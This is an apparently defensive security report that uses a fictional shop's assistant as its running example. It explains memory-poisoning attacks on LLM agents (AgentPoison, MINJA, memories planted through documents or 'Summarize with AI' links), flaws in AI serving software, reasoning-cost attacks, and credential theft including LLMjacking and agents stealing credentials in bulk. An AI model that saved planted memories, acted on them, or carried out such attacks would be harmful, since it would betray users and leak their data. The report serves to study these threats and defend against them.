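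The attack can fail during storage or retrieval. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that memory software may summarise or filter what it saves, so the harmful part can get lost. Even a note that is saved intact may never come up in a search.

Of the 34 attacks on memory and document stores that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 31 take effect when the agent retrieves or recalls the planted content. Lasting control is a goal in 15 of them. Chu sorts attacks by the delay between planting and harm:

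| Class | Delay | Example at Pellow |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | None; both happen in one call to the model | An email makes the assistant forward an order at once |
| T2 | Within one session | Text in one email changes a reply later in the session |
| T3 | Across sessions | The false refund note |
| T4 | Not tied to sessions | A backdoor in the weights waits for its trigger, or behaviour slowly drifts with no single planted item |

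In a T3 attack, the save in the first session and the read in a later one both look ordinary, and a monitor that checks one session at a time never checks the two together. In April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that tested T3 or T4 attacks. *MemoryDojo* now covers T3. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a memory-poisoning benchmark that also covers T3.

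Attackers often use prompt injection to plant the note, for example by putting an instruction to save it in the document. Blocking the sender won't remove the note, so it can still cause harm after the attacker loses access. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the company Conscia says that the effect of prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while a planted memory can act weeks later in a conversation unrelated to the attacker. When the assistant recalls the note, it has no suspicious email to inspect and may treat the note as a record of what Pellow wants. Dash and colleagues found that existing defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning.

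### How much access the attacker needs

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gave the attacker the most access. The attacker can write a few entries directly into the store, knows the embedding model, and needs a trigger phrase to appear in the user's question. The researchers searched for triggers that move any question containing them to a part of the vector space close to the planted entries and far from the genuine ones.

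Researchers planted 20 poisoned entries among a driving agent's 23,000 stored experiences, 4 among a question-answering agent's 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and 2 among a health-records agent's 700 past cases. On average, 81.2% of questions containing the attacker's trigger retrieved only poisoned entries. In 59.4% of those cases, the agent chose the action the attacker wanted. Overall, 62.6% of tests ended in the intended harm, such as a simulated collision.

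That last figure is higher than the first two would imply, about 48%. Partly poisoned search results may have caused some of the harm, and some of the agents made many mistakes even without an attack. The paper's headline success rate of over 80% is much closer to the retrieval figure than to the rate of harm.

Few attackers can write directly to an agent's memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that an ordinary user carries out only by sending queries. The attack relies on a memory that all users share, in which the agent saves past queries and its own reasoning as examples to follow.

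An attacker could poison the memory of an agent that answers questions about medical records by asking routine questions about patient A and adding a claim that A's data has moved to patient B's file. The agent repeats the claim in its reasoning and saves the result. The attacker then asks again with shorter and shorter versions of the claim, and the agent fills in the missing part from its saved examples. Eventually the memory holds innocent-looking questions paired with reasoning that leads to the wrong patient's file. When a doctor asks about A, the agent retrieves these examples, copies the reasoning and returns B's data.

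Across agents for medical records, shopping and general questions, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the malicious reasoning that the attacker wanted to store in memory. The agents then repeated that reasoning for 76.8% of the victims' queries, a rate that ranged from 57.0% on one set of medical records to 98.9% for a shopping agent.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls these attacker models impractical because they assume direct access to the memory or the agent itself. That criticism is fair for a private assistant, but anyone can reach Pellow's assistant by emailing the shop.

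*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) assumes much less access. The attacker controls only a document or web page that the user gives to the assistant, and wants the assistant to save a false memory about the user. The attacker can't see the memory and takes no part in later conversations. The table covers memories meant to change an agent's actions, such as a false preference for uploading files to a certain address. The last two columns are for later tasks related to the planted memory.

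| Model | Saved the memory | Memory recalled | Acted on it once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The models differed most in what they saved. Sonnet rarely saved a planted memory, but it still acted on 60% of those the researchers showed it. Planted memories worked best when they looked like useful background for the task, because the model could follow them while appearing to do what the user asked. For unrelated tasks, recall fell to 13–18%.

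Measured end to end, the attack succeeded in 3.0% to 66.0% of related tasks, depending on the model, and in at most 5.0% of unrelated ones. These figures are a better guide to the risk than the 60% to 89% in the paper's abstract, which counts only memories the agent had already recalled.

The software around the model also affects how often it saves planted memories. GPT-5.5 saved fewer when the researchers ran it with document formatting and memory tools modelled on Claude's or Gemini's. The researchers also chose 25 attacks that had already worked and tried them in the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, where 24 planted the memory. This shows that the method carries over to real products, but gives little indication of how often it would succeed.

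### When the memory already holds genuine entries

A nearly empty memory makes poisoning easy, because the search has little else to return. Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues repeated MINJA on a medical agent running on GPT-4o mini (*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, 2026). The attack succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but only about 7% of the time when the memory held six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient. Doubling the number of attack queries made little difference, but having the agent retrieve ten entries instead of three raised the rate to 38%.

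This experiment involved one pair of patients and small, old models. The agent also compared texts by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other, which favours entries that repeat the question's wording. When Dong and colleagues, who used vectors instead, raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of medical records, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another and from 98.9% to 97.8% for the shopping agent. They suggest that questions in the first set are short and alike, so genuine entries are more likely to be retrieved instead of the planted ones.

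The number of genuine entries close to the question seems to protect an agent more than the size of its memory does. AgentPoison worked against 23,000 entries because its trigger moved the question away from all of them. For Pellow, a false note about ordinary refunds would compete with many genuine entries, but one about a rarely discussed subject might compete with none.

### Companies that plant recommendations

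The best-documented real-world cases are advertising. In February, researchers at Microsoft (2026) described companies that put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled prompt to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts also included whole passages of marketing copy.

Over 60 days, the researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 companies in links sent by email. The companies were all real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Free software lets website owners add the buttons easily.

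This method would work even on a model that perfectly separated instructions from data, because the text arrives as the user's own message. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many memories changed. Success varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in its own Copilot. The companies wanted assistants to recommend them, but the same buttons could plant something more harmful.

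### What the defences cost

Pellow could let only its staff's messages create memories. That would block the false refund note, but it would also make the memory much less useful, because the assistant learns most of what it knows about customers from their emails. It also wouldn't stop a staff member from clicking a "Summarize with AI" button. Keeping a separate memory for each customer would stop MINJA unless the attacker took over someone else's account, but the assistant could no longer use one customer's solved problem to help another.

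Agents are generally safer when they save less. Dash and colleagues found that agents that write to memory and retrieve from it more aggressively are easier to exploit. But saving less isn't a complete defense, because *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed for agents that save only selected information.

A simpler option is to tell the model not to save anything that outside content asks it to remember. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this on memories meant to change how the assistant talks or what it believes. A basic instruction barely helped GPT-5.5, which still saved 94.6% of them. An instruction refined by automated search cut the rate to 6.2% or less in all six models, but Kimi's rate rose to 64.6% after the attacker adapted to the instruction. With either instruction, the assistants still saved memories when users asked directly, but this doesn't show whether they still picked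 up helpful facts from documents.

Source labels record where each entry came from. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes giving each entry the lower of two trust scores, one for its source and one for its content. If Pellow scored customer emails at 0.3, a note from one would get no more than 0.3, however convincing it sounded. Any summary based on the note would have the same limit. The drawback is that true information from strangers, such as a customer's correct address, gets the same low score.

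Scoring entries by their content alone works badly. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues tested a filter that scored entries by checking the agent's output and looking for suspicious patterns. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, it rejected all 23 entries that reached it, including harmless ones, and left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries with perfect scores, but 54 of them were poisoned. In one of Dong and colleagues' medical tests, a model asked to flag anything risky caught 123 of 135 attack queries but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless ones.

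Expiry limits how long a planted note stays in memory, but an attacker who can send queries at any time can plant one just before the victim asks a question. Expiry also removes old notes that are still true. Pellow might reasonably let a note about a late parcel expire after a month but keep one about a customer's allergy to a packing material for years, so somebody has to classify each note.

Researchers have paid little attention to clean-up. Of the 452 safeguards that Truong-Le and colleagues collected, 14 repair a compromised system, for example by cleaning its memory, and two deal with recovery after an attack. Microsoft advises people to look through their assistant's saved memories, delete any they don't recognise, and consider a full reset after clicking a suspicious link. That is manageable for one person's assistant, but Pellow's assistant may hold thousands of notes, and a false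 note about refunds is hard to tell from a true one.

Deleting everything removes the useful notes along with the poisoned ones. With source labels, Pellow could delete only what came from the attacker's email, including later summaries based on it. Restoring an old copy of a document store is simpler, but it doesn't remove notes that the assistant wrote after reading the poisoned version or passed to other agents.

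Pellow can also stop relying on memory for decisions where a mistake would be expensive. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues suggest checking claims such as a redirected patient record against a database that the agent can't alter. Pellow's assistant could take bank details only from the payment system, even if its notes contain different ones. This requires an extra lookup and works only where a reliable record exists, so it can't confirm, for example, that a customer prefers a certain brand of lamp.

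## Flaws in the software and hardware that run models

Filtering what Pellow's assistant remembers would achieve little if an intruder controlled the server that stores its notes. An intruder can gain that control through flaws in the programs that carry a customer's question to the model. The chip that computes the answer can also have flaws.

### The path of a request

Suppose a customer types a question into the chat window on Pellow's website. The web interface passes it to a workflow builder such as Langflow, a popular program in which staff connect steps like "look up the order" and "ask the model" by drawing lines between boxes. If the question is simple, the workflow calls Pellow's small model through an inference engine, such as vLLM or Ollama, which loads the weights and produces the answer one text token at a time. The calculations run on a graphics processor (GPU), which Pellow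 may rent and share with the provider's other customers. Larger firms often add Ray, a framework that divides the work among many machines.

Many of these tools come from research settings where everyone on the network was a colleague. Ray's documentation tells operators to supply a safe network and trusted code, and to enforce isolation outside Ray. Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) that the open-source version had no login until November 2025. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* names Langflow, Ollama and four other tools that ship without a login.

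The missing login is especially dangerous because some of these tools are built to run other people's code. Levin (2026), in *Unauthenticated RCE in Langflow*, calls running such code Langflow's core feature and notes that it makes ordinary security scanners raise constant false alarms. If Pellow puts such a tool on the open internet, a stranger can run programs on Pellow's server much as an employee would.

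Nobody seems to know how many servers are open in this way. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports a scan that found 36,769 exposed AI services, only 2% of which required a login. Other researchers have counted more than 230,000 exposed Ray servers and 300,000 exposed Ollama servers. The scans probably differ in what they count, and some of the Ray servers are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

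### Langflow

Langflow lets users publish a workflow that visitors can run without an account. The server was supposed to run the saved version. But according to the original advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-VWMF-PQ79-VJVX* (2026), a visitor could send a replacement workflow with the request, and the server would run any Python code in it without checking that the workflow came from the owner. Langflow had fixed a similar flaw in 2025 by requiring a login, but public workflows are meant to run without one.

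The advisory came out at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. The security company Sysdig put vulnerable decoy servers online within hours and recorded the first attack at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after publication (Sysdig, *CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). Nobody had published a working attack by then, but the advisory contained enough detail to build one.

The first attackers only checked whether the decoy server would run a command. About 25 hours after the advisory, another attacker copied the server's environment variables, which on a typical real server would have included keys and passwords. Attacks on the decoys came from six network addresses within 48 hours, though Sysdig suspects that one operator used four of them and another used the other two.

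Decoys can show that attackers are trying, but not how many real companies they reach. Sysdig also has no count of exposed Langflow servers. It infers that there are many from Langflow's 145,000 GitHub stars, which are more like bookmarks than installations.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) provides better evidence of real attacks through its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA added this flaw on 25 March and gave federal agencies until 8 April to fix it, according to the copy of its entry in GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026).

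### Ray

Ray's best-known flaw is that it runs any job submitted by anyone who can reach its control page. The developers dispute that this is a flaw, because they never intended Ray for open networks. MITRE's *ShadowRay*, an entry in a public record of attack campaigns, dates the first known attacks to September 2023.

*ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, active in November 2025. The attackers used Ray's scheduling to start their program on every machine in a cluster, so they didn't need another flaw to spread. They stole data and credentials, but mainly mined cryptocurrency. To avoid notice, they held processor use to about 60% and hid the GPU work from Ray's monitoring, which showed 0% GPU use while the miner was running.

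The GPUs make these clusters valuable. The attackers looked for NVIDIA's A100, which rents for $3 to $4 an hour. At that rate, a hijacked machine with eight A100s provides $576 to $768 of computing a day.

Ray added an optional login in November 2025 but left it off by default (GCVE, *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888*, 2025). By January 2026, several established botnets (networks of hijacked computers) were using the old flaw, according to Toyama's *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (2026).

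Another flaw let a malicious web page send commands to Ray through the browser of someone on the same network, even if Ray was kept off the internet. Ray blocked requests whose label identified the sender as a browser, but a browser can change that label (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*). CISA listed the flaw on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to fix it or stop using Ray (The Next Web, *CISA orders a three-day patch*).

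### How quickly attackers exploit a flaw

The Langflow flaw took 20 hours, but others in the same kind of software have taken months. CVE numbers identify entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

| Flaw | Made public or fixed | Exploitation known by |
|---|---|---|
| Ray, job submission (CVE-2023-48022) | November 2023 | September 2023 |
| Ray, browser check (CVE-2025-62593) | November 2025 | 17 August 2026 |
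| Langflow, request origin (CVE-2025-34291) | December 2025 | 29 May 2026 |
| Langflow, code injection (CVE-2026-0768) | 9 January 2026 | 29 August 2026 |
| Langflow, public workflows (CVE-2026-33017) | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 |

The dates for the slower Langflow cases come from a government alert, CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), and from GCVE's *CVE-2026-0768* (2026). The second flaw went 232 days before anyone recorded an attack, even though it also let a stranger run code. Arghire (2026) reported the attacks on 1 September in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*. Some gaps in the table may be too long, since earlier attacks can go unnoticed.

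The 20-hour gap may understate how long some attackers had to prepare. Levin described a critical flaw in Langflow's public workflows in February. If it was the same flaw, those attackers could have known about it five weeks before the advisory.

Sysdig cites a project that tracks more than 83,000 vulnerabilities. The project puts the median time to exploitation at 771 days in 2018 and hours in 2024. The median covers only flaws that attackers exploit, so it doesn't mean that they will use a typical new flaw within hours. But Pellow can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will use, and organisations typically take about 20 days to install a fix.

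Anyone who applied the three-day delay for new packages to Langflow in March would have left their server open to attack for more than two of those days, unless they took it off the internet.

### Ollama and vLLM

Inference engines have had equally serious flaws, though with less evidence of attacks. A flaw in Ollama, published in May 2026, was that it didn't check whether a model file contained as much data as it declared. If the file declared too much, Ollama read past the end of the data into other parts of the server's memory. A stranger could upload such a file and get back other people's prompts, the system prompt, and environment variables, according to Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026). The figure of over 300,000 in ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (2026) is the number of servers that could be at risk, not the number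 that lost data.

The vLLM attack took two steps. First, an attacker could send an invalid image to trigger an error message that revealed a location in the server's memory. Servers randomise these locations to make attacks harder, but the leak cut the number of guesses needed from four billion to an estimated eight or so, according to *CVE-2026-22778* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). The attacker could then use a separate flaw in video-decoding software to run code. Only servers that accept video were vulnerable, and Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks when the flaw became public.

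### Requests that keep a model busy

An attacker who can't get into a server may still be able to overload it, sometimes through an ordinary bug. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a bug that let anyone exhaust a vLLM server's memory through its support for a particular image model. Version 0.25.0 fixes it.

Valid requests can cause a similar problem, which no update will fully fix. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for that text. In 2025 Kumar and colleagues described OverThink, an attack that hides a harmless but laborious puzzle in a page the model will read. The model works on the puzzle, then answers the original question correctly, so the user notices only a delay. Older models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote up to 18 times as much reasoning as usual on one set of questions and up to 46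 times as much on another.

Suppose Pellow's assistant answers 2,000 questions a day, using 1,000 reasoning tokens for each, at an invented price of $10 per million tokens. The reasoning costs $20 a day. If every answer required 18 times as much reasoning, it would cost $360 a day, and at 46 times it would cost $920. An attacker probably couldn't get the puzzle into every answer. If one question in 20 led to the poisoned page, the 18-fold increase would raise the daily cost of reasoning to $37.

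A hostile tool could drive up an agent's costs by repeatedly returning messages that its results are incomplete and that the agent should request the next page. Each call usually sends the whole conversation so far back to the model. If every call adds 1,000 tokens of text, the model processes 15,000 tokens in total over five calls and 1,275,000 over 50. Making ten times as many calls therefore increases the text processed 85-fold, although many providers charge less for text they have recently processed.

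A customer can run up costs without any prompt injection by submitting very hard questions. Hiding a puzzle in a web page to do the same is close to prompt injection.

Pellow could limit the reasoning, tool calls and spending for each request, but a tight limit would also cut off hard questions from legitimate users. A daily spending cap protects the budget, but an attacker who uses up the day's allowance can shut the assistant down until the next day.

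### Bit flips on a shared GPU

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge. Repeatedly reading one row can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change a 0 to a 1 or the reverse, an effect known as Rowhammer. In 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto used it to damage AI models on an NVIDIA GPU, in an attack they called GPUHammer.

A single flipped bit cut the accuracy of an image classifier from about 80% to 0.1%. The classifier stored each weight as a 16-bit number, in which five bits set the scale. Flipping the highest of those five multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.1 becomes about 6,554 and dominates the calculations that depend on it.

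The attack needs unusual conditions. The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim and get the victim's weights into a part of memory where a bit can be flipped. The researchers found only eight bits they could flip on the card they attacked, an A6000, and none on an A100, which uses a different type of memory. The card's error correction also had to be off. Error correction fixes single flips, but turning it on made models up to 10% slower and reduced usable memory by about 6%.

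The Langflow attackers needed only one web request to a publicly reachable server to get keys they could use or sell. A GPUHammer attacker needs access to the right hardware, and the attack leaves a model that has obviously stopped working. Sabotage might appeal to a rival or a hostile state, but criminals have much easier ways to make money. If Pellow rents a shared GPU, it should ask whether error correction is on, but closing an exposed workflow builder is far more urgent.

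### How ordinary these bugs are

The bugs themselves in AI servers are mostly ordinary software bugs with known remedies. CISA's entry for the March Langflow flaw puts it in long-established categories such as code injection and missing authentication. In August, CISA listed another Langflow flaw alongside flaws in a web server and a remote-management tool, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities* (2026). Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) reports that exploiting vulnerabilities has been the most common way into organisations of all kinds for six years running. Mining cryptocurrency on hijacked servers isn't new either.

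The AI setting matters more for what an intruder gains. In August, Microsoft (2026) described intrusions into three AI systems: a LiteLLM gateway, a Kestra workflow server, and RAGFlow, a program for searching documents with a model. At the gateway, the intruders took provider keys and a database password, then used the password to copy more keys from the gateway's database. At RAGFlow, they altered the program to send them any provider key entered later, so a company that suspected a theft and replaced its keys there would have exposed the new ones too.

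Other servers also hold valuable credentials. In August, attackers used a flaw in MLflow, a tool for tracking AI experiments, to send requests to internal addresses and steal cloud credentials (Arghire, 2026, *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*). This technique is old and works on many kinds of web software. Access to the models is also worth stealing. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* describes attackers who run their own AI work through other people's exposed servers.

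Attackers have also learned how this software works. On Wiz's decoys, they read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because no file contained it. On a Langflow decoy, an attacker hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Anthropic's coding agent, where an administrator would be less likely to question it.

The remedies are familiar, but many operators don't apply them. Sysdig suggests that data science teams often run these tools outside the company's normal security reviews and update them less promptly. This management problem seems easier to fix than a model's inability to separate instructions from data.

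A login alone isn't enough, because the login can have bugs too. LiteLLM had one in the part that connects to MCP tools. When a credential failed the check, the server granted unrestricted access, so even a single character worked as a password. Wiz saw attackers exploit this bug against its decoys. Pellow would do better to keep its gateway, workflow builder and model server off the public internet, so that an attacker would have to get into its network before trying the login.

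## Stolen credentials and misused permissions

An attacker with a valid credential can log in without exploiting a bug. Keeping Pellow's servers off the public internet doesn't help much if the credential opens an account at another company, such as an email service or a model provider. In Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, compromised identities were behind 83% of the compromises recorded in the second half of 2025. That figure covers every kind of organisation and includes attacks that tricked employees over the phone as well as those that used tokens stolen from outside services.

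### How an assistant gets permission to act

When an employee connects Pellow's assistant to the support inbox, the email service asks her to sign in and shows her a consent screen that lists what the assistant would be allowed to do. If she approves, the service issues an access token, which the assistant attaches to every later request. The assistant never receives her password. Most large online services do this through a standard called OAuth.

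Each token has a scope, which is the set of actions it permits, and a lifetime, after which the service rejects it. An access token often lasts about an hour. To save the employee from signing in every hour, the service usually also issues a refresh token, which the assistant can use for weeks or months to get new access tokens.

Most services accept a token from whoever presents it. The employee entered her password and her second factor (such as a code from her phone) when she gave consent, and the service doesn't ask for them again. Anyone who copies the token has the same access until it expires or somebody revokes it. The token's value to a thief depends on the scope.

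| Connection | What the job needs | What Pellow might grant to save time | What a thief could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Read and answer the support inbox | Every staff mailbox | Collect password-reset links for other services |
| Orders | Read one customer's orders at a time | The whole customer database | Copy every customer's address |
| Code repository | Propose a change to a product page | Administrator rights | Publish code on Pellow's site |
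| Model provider | Call two models, up to a daily limit | Every model, with no limit | Resell the access |

### The confused deputy

An attacker can also misuse a permission without stealing anything, by tricking a program that has the permission into using it for them. Such a program is called a confused deputy. Norm Hardy coined the term in 1988 to describe a compiler that could write to a protected folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same folder, the compiler overwrote it.

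At Pellow, a man signs in to the chat window with his own account and asks where order 4417 is going. The order belongs to his former partner. The assistant looks it up and gives him her new address.

The fault is that no part of the system checked whether this customer was allowed to read this order. The assistant has to serve every customer, so the database lets it read every order. This is not prompt injection, because the man is a real user with a real question and hid no instructions in anything.

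Pellow can fix this without changing the model. The order tool should take the customer's identity from the login session and return only that customer's orders. If the model supplied the identity instead, the man could claim to be his former partner.

### The Drift token theft

Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams, sells an AI chat assistant called Drift. Companies put it on their websites and often connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. These connections required Salesloft to hold tokens that gave access to those companies' data.

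The intruder started in Salesloft's GitHub account. According to Infosecurity Magazine's article *Salesloft*, the company said the intruder had access between March and June 2025, downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. The intruder then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took customers' tokens. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either system, or why it kept the tokens in the Drift environment.

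According to Google's account in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the attacker used the tokens from 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker counted the records of each type, then queried for user lists and support cases. Google thinks the main aim was to find more credentials, because the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Support cases are a likely place to find these, since people paste them in when they ask for help.

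Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The Hacker News also reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that the breach affected them. It is still unclear how many organisations lost data, because some of the 700 may have lost nothing and other affected companies may not have said so publicly.

The customers' own defences missed the theft mainly because the data went from Salesforce's servers to the attacker without passing through the customers' office firewalls. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) points out that Salesforce trusts these tokens, so the attacker didn't need to steal a password or get around the second factor. The requests appeared to Salesforce to come from an application that the customer had approved.

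But the attack left traces. Of the 20 network addresses that Google published, 18 were exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. A sales assistant has no obvious reason to connect through Tor. The attacker deleted the query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived. A customer who watched how Drift used its access could have noticed the theft, though probably few companies monitor a chat assistant that closely.

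Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, twelve days after the first known theft. A week later, Google found that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to access a very small number of accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially stolen.

Drift's language model played no part in any of this. But a chat assistant needs access to other systems to be useful, so the company that sells it collects tokens from all its customers in one place.

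### Vercel and an employee's AI tool

In 2026 a similar attack reached Vercel, the cloud company that runs the skills.sh registry, even though Vercel had never bought the AI product involved. Vercel and the product's maker have both published accounts of the attack, which agree on the main points.

Context.ai offered a workspace where AI agents made documents and presentations and could act in a user's other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions in the company's Google Workspace. Trend Micro traces an intrusion at Context.ai to a password-stealing program around February.

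According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems that stored customers' environment variables. Vercel lets customers mark a variable as sensitive, which prevents its value from being read later. The attacker decrypted variables that customers hadn't marked, some of which may have held passwords or keys. Vercel first reported that a limited subset of customers was affected, then reported a small number of additional accounts. It found no tampering with the software packages it publishes.

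Context.ai noticed an intruder in its cloud systems in March. It hired investigators, warned one customer and shut the systems down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens. Shutting down a server doesn't cancel tokens already copied from it, because the issuing service still accepts them.

### LLMjacking

Some thieves use or resell a victim's paid access to AI models rather than taking the victim's data. Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" for this, and researchers documented the first cases in mid-2024.

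The attack starts with a credential, such as a model provider's key, a cloud account's token or an exposed GitHub token. The attacker checks which models it can reach. CyberInsider reports that attackers at first used only models the victim had already turned on, but by the summer of 2024 they were turning on new ones themselves. IT Brief Australia describes an intruder who used an exposed GitHub token to activate AI services in the victim's cloud account, rent computing power and request a higher limit on graphics processors.

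The attacker can then sell the access. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in reselling. Google calls the resale services "LLM Mixers". A mixer pools access from many stolen accounts behind one address. When a buyer sends it a question, the mixer forwards the question with a victim's credential, and the provider bills the victim. Prices for stolen credentials more than doubled in 2026, according to The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*.

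Pillar Security found a similar division of labour in attacks on AI servers that their owners had left open. Techzine reports that the company's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. Three linked groups found the servers, checked that they worked and sold access to them.

*The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which Google published on 2 November, draws on incidents that its Mandiant investigators handled. In the passage that Muncaster quotes, victims' fraudulent charges were "exceeding $100,000 in a single day", and the total reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the access. The passage doesn't give a typical loss. A less detailed Thai press release carried by newswit (2026) credits Google's threat report for the fourth quarter with a figure of up to $100,000 a day in some cases, which understates the worst incidents.

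Google expects criminals to prefer LLMjacking to mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, likely because LLMjacking is more lucrative. A hijacked Ray machine with eight A100 processors provides at most $768 of computing a day, so it would take about 130 of them to match $100,000. This comparison probably overstates the difference a little, because the $100,000 is what the victim owes, and a reseller presumably has to charge less than the provider does.

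The charges can also build up before anyone looks at a bill. Business Standard (2026) describes a case from May in which an attacker sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

Attackers also have motives other than money. Google suspects a group linked to China of running freely downloadable models inside cloud accounts it had broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). This would keep the group's prompts from reaching a commercial provider that might notice what it was doing.

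### Thousands of credentials in six hours

The same Google report, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, describes a criminal who used AI agents to steal credentials in bulk. The campaign probably took place between April and June, the period the report covers. Mandiant's investigators traced it to someone who seemed to be motivated by money.

That person first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then used an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions to set up a group of agents there. Within six hours the agents had compromised thousands of credentials. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that the credentials belonged to third parties, so the attacker mainly used the first victim's systems as a base for attacking others.

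The agents scanned for targets, collected the credentials, fixed problems and switched between network addresses, all without an operator. ITPro also reports that the AI planned and built the campaign. A person still chose the goal, got into the first organisation, and supplied the prompt and the playbooks that the agents followed. Google said in September that it had not seen a real attack that was fully autonomous. By November, Google Threat Intelligence Group was saying that attackers were increasingly moving to autonomous groups of agents.

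The speed matters more to a defender than the exact degree of autonomy. Even 2,000 credentials in six hours would be one every eleven seconds, faster than a security team can call the owners and ask them to replace their keys. The traffic also came from the first victim's addresses, so it looked legitimate.

### How much the identity defences help

Working back through these incidents gives some idea of what each defence would have changed, though that is weaker evidence than a controlled test.

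Narrow scopes have the clearest support. The stolen tokens for Drift's email connection opened only the accounts connected to Drift, and Google states that the attacker could not have used them to reach any other account in the same company. At Vercel, a token that could only edit one folder of documents would probably not have led to the takeover of a whole account. But narrow scopes don't protect the data a tool needs. If a chat assistant has to read support cases, a thief with its token can read any passwords people have pasted into them.

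Short-lived tokens help most when a stolen credential would otherwise sit unused for months. Mandiant investigated an intrusion at a global healthcare organisation that involved a long-lived credential from a software build system. If the system had issued short-lived tokens instead, an old one would have expired. Short-lived tokens help much less against an attacker who is ready to act, because an hour is enough time to send many times 200,000 requests. The Drift attacker also stole refresh tokens, so the attack wouldn't have ended just because the access tokens expired. Renewing a token sometimes requires a separate secret that belongs to the application, but a vendor may store that secret next to the tokens.

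A service can make a copied token harder to use by tying it to a cryptographic key that only the real application holds. This protects against theft better than a short token lifetime does, provided the thief can't also copy the key.

Many assistants act under an employee's own account, so they can do everything the employee can, and the logs make it hard to tell whether the employee or the assistant took an action. Mandiant describes an intruder who hijacked a developer's live session with an AI coding assistant, used it to install a password-stealing program and collected the developer's GitHub tokens. The intruder would have gained less if the assistant had run under its own account, with no access to the developer's credentials. Pellow could also have shut off the assistant in such a case without locking out the employee.

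A separate identity can make the confused deputy worse, though. Pellow's order assistant already has its own identity, and the problem is that this one identity can read every order. The rule should combine both parties' rights:

allowed = (what the assistant may do) ∩ (what the person it is serving may do)

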